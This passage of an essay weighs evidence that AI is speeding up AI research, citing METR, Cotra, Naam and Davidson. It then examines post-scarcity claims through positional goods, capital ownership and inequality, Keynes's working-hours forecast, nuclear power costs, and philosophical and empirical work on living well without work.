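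Naam wrote before METR's assessment, as did Cunningham and colleagues. Naam argued in part that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and a doubled pace at Anthropic weakens that argument. But Naam asks whether the loop could sustain itself, while Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping researchers now. AI could be speeding up research a lot even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

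Cotra's figure can be put into the model using METR's trend line, which rises by about 29 points a year. If the whole tenfold gain came during those 29 points, each point made researchers about 8 percent faster. Labour counts for only half of research in Cotra's calculation, so each point raised total research productivity by about 4 percent. That is about a quarter of the 15 percent threshold, and little more than half of the 7 percent threshold for tenfold growth in algorithms. The calculation treats Anthropic's scale as identical to Epoch's, and it averages over a year in which the latest models may have helped much more than the first ones. Still, Cotra and Naam disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

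Cotra and Naam also draw different conclusions from the fact that ideas become harder to find. Cotra argues that AI must already be helping researchers enormously, since progress has stayed fast. Naam argues that each further gain will be harder to achieve and the loop will weaken. Both can be right about the present, but Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year holds only if AI's help keeps growing faster than the difficulty of the work.

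In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson says he now expects AI to take over all AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He thinks the evidence shows that better models add a great deal of research labour. He also thinks it counts against the strictest theories of bottlenecks he has seen economists endorse, because progress roughly doubled while computing power grew no faster. But a shortage of experiments could still slow research later. Davidson thinks the outcome "could go either way", and expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion.

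His inference about bottlenecks depends on AI having caused the acceleration. If Anthropic sped up because it learned to train reasoning models, the evidence shows that one new method was very productive, but we can infer much less from it about what machine researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

### Data that would decide the matter

An AI company could run an experiment to measure the response that Cunningham and colleagues had to guess. It could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams, leave the others with the previous one, and compare the improvements each group found over several months. Lines of code would be a poor measure, since the studies of programmers found that code grows much faster than finished software. A better measure would be how much computing power each new method saved when the company used it to train a large model.

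A similar experiment could vary the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments separately. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest first asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders have almost no figures for spending on AI labour, and little reliable information about the computing power that developers have used to train models since 2024. Kaplan's disclosure provides a small part of the missing information.

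Comparing companies would help identify the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If it came from reasoning models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have probably already had most of the benefit, and their progress should stay near its present rate. If it came from AI doing research, both should speed up again as their models become as capable as the ones Anthropic's researchers now use. To make this comparison, METR or another evaluator would need the same access at all three companies and permission to publish more of its findings.

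Better tests are also necessary. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. An index built from tests that models have nearly mastered could miss an acceleration or show a false one.

The definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires outside inputs to be held constant, and none of these measurements would do that. A laboratory could do it on a small scale by setting aside a fixed number of chips and having successive generations of AI agents improve the training of one model without human help. If each generation found larger percentage gains than the last in the same time, even after the easiest ideas had been used, that would be direct evidence of a loop strong enough to sustain itself. The nanoGPT contest already keeps the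 hardware fixed, but people still make most of the improvements.

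## Whether abundance would come without effort, and whether people would live well in it

AI could improve itself without human help and still not make anyone's life easier. Post-scarcity writers expect machines to also make work optional. Critics object that some things would stay scarce, that people had to work and fight for the prosperity they have, that engineers have promised goods that cost almost nothing before, and that people need difficulty to live well.

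### Land, rank and attention

A positional good is one that people value because others lack it, such as the highest rank in a profession. The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term, argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for such goods. He never clearly defined the term, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that he meant it more broadly, to cover all scarce goods whose supply people can hardly increase without making them worse.

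| What limits the supply | Example | Effect of greater demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nature or history | Natural landscapes, paintings by Old Masters | The price rises |
| The good's appeal lies in its rarity | Status symbols | Making more of them destroys their appeal |
| Crowding | Quiet suburbs, undiscovered tourist destinations | Extra users spoil them |

Suppose a lake has room for two hundred houses and a thousand families want one. If every family's income rises tenfold, the price of a house can rise tenfold too, and the same two hundred families will live there. Candidates for leadership jobs compete with qualifications instead of money. If thirty people apply for three posts and all of them first earn another degree, twenty-seven will still be rejected, and all thirty will have spent more years studying. Hirsch thought much of this competition was wasteful, and machines that freed people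 from other work would leave them more time for it.

Human attention has a similar limit. If everybody spends an hour a day listening to others, the average person cannot be listened to for more than an hour a day. An AI system could listen for longer, but that would not help someone who wants other people's admiration.

Lee (2016) replies in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* that Hirsch took a sound idea in a "needlessly gloomy direction". Tyssedal also corrects Hirsch's description of this competition as zero-sum, where one person can gain only what another loses. A town can add a few houses without ruining a suburb, build a road to relieve congestion or turn farmland back into wilderness. People can also seek distinction in different fields, so a society with more sports has more champions.

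By definition, post-scarcity requires only that most goods be cheap, and Keynes had already made an exception for the wish to feel superior. People could therefore have cheap food, medicine and energy and still compete fiercely for lakeside houses. If they had to earn money to compete, some would keep working even though nobody needed to.

### Who would own the machines

Machines could make goods cheap and still leave people without the means to buy them. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argue that full automation would concentrate income among people who already own capital, such as machines, buildings and companies. In the past, they think, inequality from accumulating capital tended to correct itself. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as hammers multiplied, their owners earned less from each one and workers' wages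 rose. Robots that could use the hammers would remove this correction. Capital's share of income in developed countries, historically between 20 and 40 percent, would then approach 100 percent.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

| Distribution | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American incomes before redistribution | 0.42 |
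| Incomes in South Africa in 2014, the most unequal on record | 0.63 |
| American wealth | 0.75 |
| American ownership of publicly traded shares | well over 0.9 |
| Incomes after full automation (illustrative) | 0.95 |

The last figure assumes that everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. In practice the rich tend to save a larger share of their income and find better investments. If one fortune grows by 8 percent a year and another by 5 percent, the ratio between them quadruples in fifty years. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machinery with underused labour.

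To prevent this, Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because owners can invest where taxes are lower. Fast growth would make avoidance easier. An investor with equal holdings in two countries, earning 5 percent a year, could put all new investment in the one with lower taxes and would have twice as much there as in the other after about a decade. At a return of 100 percent, this would take less than a year.

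Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds a rising capital share plausible but thinks that labour's share would fall to zero only under extreme assumptions. Machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Unlimited growth requires that, however many machines there are,

yearly return on another machine > yearly loss of value + return that savers demand.

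Suppose the annual return on machines, before depreciation, falls as they multiply but never drops below 30 percent, and savers demand 5 percent after depreciation. If machines lose 20 percent of their value each year, savers need a return of only 25 percent before depreciation, so the stock of machines can keep growing forever. If faster progress makes machines obsolete sooner and the loss rises to 30 percent, savers need 35 percent, and the stock stops growing once returns fall to that level. Capital's share of income might then settle at 60 or 70 percent. Workers would still earn wages, and a tax that discouraged investment could lower them by leaving workers with less equipment.

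Albrecht's criticism matters for how taxes are designed, but it leaves much of the problem in place. Even a fall in labour's share from 60 percent to 30 percent would be an enormous change. High inequality doesn't always mean poverty, since a tiny share of a vast economy could pay for a comfortable life. But about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. If their wages disappeared, they would depend on transfers however cheap goods became.

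In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the economic historian Aaron Benanav describes abundance as a social relationship in which nobody's livelihood is at stake, not as a level of output that technology has to reach. He thinks people could create it without full automation by sharing the necessary work and guaranteeing everyone the goods they need. By this standard, a fully automated economy owned by a few people might not be abundant. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) favours less radical policies that would spread the ownership of capital more widely.

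Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need high rewards to encourage hard work. But workers would lose the power to strike if nobody needed their labor. Trammell and Patel answer that people can hold power through their ability to disrupt society, even if production no longer depends on them. That may be true, but the ability to disrupt society is an unattractive basis for a democracy.

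### Keynes's forecast after nearly a century

In the past, people have had to fight for a share of growing output. During the British Industrial Revolution, wages lagged behind output per worker for about sixty years. In France in 1936, nearly two million workers went on strike, many occupying their factories, before a new left-wing government introduced a forty-hour week and two weeks of paid holiday. Critics of the idea of effortless abundance conclude that new machines do not shorten the working day unless people organise to demand it.

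*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* is a good test because Keynes predicted both income and working hours for 2030. Crafts (2021) compares the forecast with British records in *The 15-Hour Week*, and Friedman (2015) does the same for the United States in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*.

| Measure | Forecast for 2030 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British output per person | 4 to 8 times the 1930 level | Just over 5 times by 2011 |
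| American output per person | 4 to 8 times | On course for 8 times, as of 2015 |
| American median family income | 4 to 8 times, if Keynes meant the typical family | About 3.5 times in a century, at the 1947–2012 rate |
| Weekly paid work, British men | 15 hours | 48 hours in 1931, 35 in 2011 |
| Weekly paid work, American workers | 15 hours | 47 hours in 1930, 38.5 in 2012 |

Keynes correctly predicted the growth in output but overestimated how far the working week would shrink. In 1930 it was reasonable to expect a steep fall in hours, because the American working week had already shrunk from 69 hours in 1830 to 47. It kept shrinking until about 1970, then stopped at just under 39 hours.

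Friedman attributes the halt mainly to inequality. The median American family's income grew by 2.8 percent a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3 percent a year from then until 2012. Typical families had little extra income to exchange for leisure, even though output per person kept rising. This explanation fits the timing well, but it fits less well with Crafts's finding that highly educated British men worked longer hours in 2014 than forty years earlier, since their incomes had generally grown faster than other people's.

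Much of the extra leisure came at the end of life. Crafts calculates that a British man aged 20 in 2011 could expect 268,000 waking hours outside paid work, up 58 percent from 169,000 in 1931. He thinks this rise is more than Keynes would have predicted. Retirement accounts for 69 percent of it, mostly because people live longer. People also have to save for retirement, which helps explain the long working week.

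Some of those hours went into unpaid work. Crafts estimates that men's expected lifetime housework and other unpaid work rose from about 12,000 hours to 44,000, as more married women took paid jobs. The earlier figure is an educated guess, but the increase shows why leisure need not grow by as much as hours of employment fall.

Gethin and Saez (2026) provide the broadest evidence against Keynes in *How Much Does the World Work?*, which uses surveys from 160 countries with 97 percent of the world's population. They found no evidence that people aged 20 to 59 work less, on average, as their countries develop. Counting those without jobs, Americans of that age worked an average of about 30 hours a week in 1900 and work about the same today. Men's hours fell, while more women entered paid employment.

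Teenagers and older people work less in richer countries, but income no longer predicts either group's hours once Gethin and Saez account for schooling and pensions. They attribute shorter hours among the richest countries mostly to labour regulations, such as limits on overtime and rules on paid leave. These are correlations, and they may understate the role of growth, because rich countries can more easily afford schools and pensions.

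Preferences probably account for some of the remaining gap. In *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan (2025) used an economic model and evidence on the hours Germans want to work to calculate that the best length for the German working week would be 37 hours, far above Keynes's fifteen. People may want new goods that Keynes could not imagine, enjoy their jobs more than earlier generations did, or work to keep up with their neighbours.

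Believers in AI abundance can reply that past machines needed people to run them. If future machines did not, history would be a poor guide to the amount of human labour needed for production. But political effort would still matter, because history gives little reason to expect rising output to shorten working lives without new laws and institutions.

### Electricity "too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a gathering of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". His defenders later claimed he meant fusion, then a secret research programme. The historian Thomas Wellock finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Too Cheap to Meter*). Days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission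 reactors, and he repeated the prediction.

Strauss was speaking for himself, and the electricity industry did not believe him. The president of a Cleveland power company called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. He was right about the economics. *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), from the investment bank Lazard, estimates the cost of electricity from new American power plants over their lifetimes, including construction and financing.

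| New plant, without subsidies | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | $175–255 |
| Combined-cycle gas | $51–129 |
| Large solar farm | $40–98 |
| Onshore wind | $37–99 |

The nuclear estimate is based on a single project, two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, and the solar and wind figures leave out the cost of covering dark or windless hours. Even so, new nuclear power is clearly far from free. Raising or lowering the price of nuclear fuel by 25 percent changes Lazard's estimate by only about $3, so free fuel would save roughly a twentieth of the total.

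Construction costs were the larger surprise. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants. Planners usually expect a technology to become cheaper as builders gain experience. Under one common guideline for reactors, costs fall 6 percent each time total capacity doubles, so after three doublings a plant should cost 83 percent of what it did at first. Costs in the United States instead rose 115 percent with each doubling, or about tenfold after three. In three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

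Between 1976 and 1987, indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72 percent of the increase in nuclear construction costs. Safety rules contributed, but so did rework, constantly changing designs and low productivity on site. Vogtle's builders tried to avoid some of these problems by making modules elsewhere and assembling them in Georgia. This did not work as promised, according to Fortune (2023), and the project finished its first reactor seven years late and $17 billion over budget.

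Forecasts for renewable energy, by contrast, have usually been too pessimistic. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared older forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Forecasts from both experts and statistical models had underestimated progress in almost all of them. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) reports a similar pattern for solar panels, wind power and batteries in a review of 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios.

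Planners misjudged reactors and solar panels in opposite directions, so the nuclear case does not show that cheap energy never arrives. These errors fit Popper's view that nobody can reliably predict how knowledge will grow. The contrast between the two technologies is also a rough guide to where costs might fall. Factories make solar panels in huge numbers and can improve each batch, whereas builders assemble a large reactor on one site under local conditions. Copies of AI software resemble the panels, but the mines, power stations and data centres that an automated economy needs may be more like the reactor.

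Altman or Musk could answer that robots would do the site work that made reactors expensive. That might remove much of the cost of labour and supervision, but it would help less where costs came from changing rules or disputes over what to build. Even solar power, the great success of recent decades, is not too cheap to meter. Lazard found that the cost of solar power rose over the past year because of tariffs, financing costs and more expensive supplies.

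### James at Chautauqua and Orwell on the machine

Some critics accept that machines could provide everything people need but doubt that people would live well as a result. In the 1890s, the American philosopher and psychologist William James tried a small version of such a life at Chautauqua, a summer community for education and religion in New York State. He came for a day out of curiosity and stayed for a week. The community had concerts, lectures, sports and good schools, and no poverty, crime or drunkenness.

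He describes the visit in his lecture "What Makes a Life Significant" (1899). To his surprise, he felt relieved to leave. The place seemed tame, and he missed what he called "precipitousness", the strength and danger of people struggling against something that might defeat them. On the train afterwards he saw a workman high on the iron frame of a building, and realised he had been overlooking the heroism of ordinary labour.

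James thought a significant life combined an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it. Hardship alone was not enough, because he saw little to admire in toil without a purpose, and many labourers endured it only for their wages. His view leaves open whether the struggle has to be necessary, since a mountaineer has an ideal and faces real danger even though nobody needs to reach the summit.

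In *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937), George Orwell, himself a socialist, objected to other socialists' picture of a future in which machines did all the work. He had gone down English coal mines for the book and had no romantic ideas about manual labour. He argued that people admire courage, strength and generosity, but can show these qualities only when there is danger, difficulty or scarcity to overcome. Machines exist to make life safe and soft, he thought, so a society that perfected them would have no use for the qualities it admired.

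Orwell anticipated the reply that people would take up crafts in their free time. He thought nobody wants to do a task more laboriously than necessary, so if machines could do everything, people would let them. Going back to hand tools, he argued, would be an affectation, like eating dinner with stone implements.

### Games and chosen obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but accepts a rule against this because the rule makes golf possible. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines satisfied every need immediately. Anyone who wanted to build a house or solve a scientific problem could do it as a game, by choosing not to ask the machines for the result.

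People often choose the more laborious method when they value the effort itself, which is evidence for Suits and against Orwell. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, yet millions of people still play, and they regard using a computer during a game as cheating. Runners likewise race over distances a car would cover in minutes.

Suits was less confident than this summary suggests. At the end of the book, his Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia who learn that they are only playing games when they build houses or make scientific discoveries. Many of them decide that life is no longer worth living. They had wanted their work to matter to someone, and difficulty alone does not make a game matter in that way.

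In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher says he thinks most paid work is bad for people and that they should welcome its end. He is more worried that machines will take over the pursuit of knowledge and the solution of moral problems, leaving people no important part in either. One response would be to enhance human bodies and minds until people could keep up. Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games, crafts and invented worlds. He argues that people would develop real skill, friendship and character there, even though the stakes would be artificial.

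Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* and imagines technology that could remove boredom directly. People might feel fascinated all day, but would their lives contain anything worth being fascinated by? He suggests that they could adopt artificial purposes, such as a goal that counts only if they reach it by their own efforts. Some natural purposes would also remain, because a machine cannot replace you when a friend wants to hear from you in particular or a tradition requires human participants.

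This last suggestion answers Suits's troubled utopians better than games do, because it keeps people useful to one another. It also brings back a limit Hirsch described. Human company and recognition would remain valuable partly because machines could not supply them, and some people might get very little of either.

### Studies of people with less need to work

The most famous study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed during the Great Depression. About three quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment relief. The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the study in 1933. Their team visited families, collected records of how people spent their days and observed life in the streets.

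The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging a fee. Men in particular drifted through the day and struggled to say what they had done. Women still had households to run and kept more of their routine. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job provides regular hours, social contact, a shared purpose and status.

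Marienthal is strong evidence that free time alone does not lead people to do worthwhile things. But the villagers were also poor, and families with less income had lower morale. Families that the researchers called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while the "apathetic" ones had 19. The study cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money, because the villagers lost both at the same time.

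Lotteries provide money without taking away anyone's job. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish lottery winners with players who had the same chance of winning. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 percent of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned roughly 11,000 kronor less each year. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 players between five and 22 years after the draw. Large prizes raised life satisfaction, and the gain did not fade. The gain was small, at about 0.04 standard deviations for a $100,000 prize, and the effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller.

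The lottery results are evidence against the idea that unearned wealth ruins people, but we can learn much less from them about life without work, because most winners kept working.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, ran a large experiment with smaller, regular payments. It gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the larger payments reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and labour market participation by two percentage points. Leisure increased more than any other use of time. A companion study found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement soon faded.

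| Study | What people gained or lost | How much work they gave up | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal | Lost jobs and most of their income | Nearly all paid work | Much worse |
| Swedish lotteries | Gained a lump sum | A little | Lasting but small gain in life satisfaction |
| OpenResearch trial | Gained $1,000 a month for three years | About 1.3 hours a week | Early gain that faded |

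Retired people are closer to what the post-scarcity writers have in mind, since many have an income without a job. Crafts reports that leisure in retirement contributes to high life satisfaction among the elderly. This is encouraging, but most retired people can look back on a career and feel they have earned their rest. Someone who had never been needed might feel differently.

All of these groups lived in societies where work was still necessary, and the unemployed of Marienthal knew that other people looked down on idleness. If nobody had to work, that stigma might disappear and friends would be free at the same time, which could make leisure much better than it was in Marienthal. But a lottery winner who grows bored can go back to a useful job, while people in a fully automated world could not. An experiment that pays some individuals cannot measure either effect, because both depend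 on everyone's circumstances changing together.

### What remains of abundance

The objection about ownership is the most serious one to abundance itself, because people with no wages, property or public support can't buy even cheap goods. But a tax or wider ownership could supply the missing income, so the objection doesn't show that abundance is impossible. The nuclear case could also undermine particular promises of abundance if mines and power stations remain expensive to build, but it gives no reason to think that every good would remain expensive.

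The other objections are compatible with cheap production but count against the idea that abundance would come without effort. People would still compete for rank and the best land, and the history of working hours suggests they would need political effort to turn higher output into free time. James and Orwell question whether abundance would be good for people, and they could be right even if it arrives. If Suits, Danaher and Bostrom are right that chosen difficulty can replace need, living well in abundance would still take effort, though people could choose what to work at.
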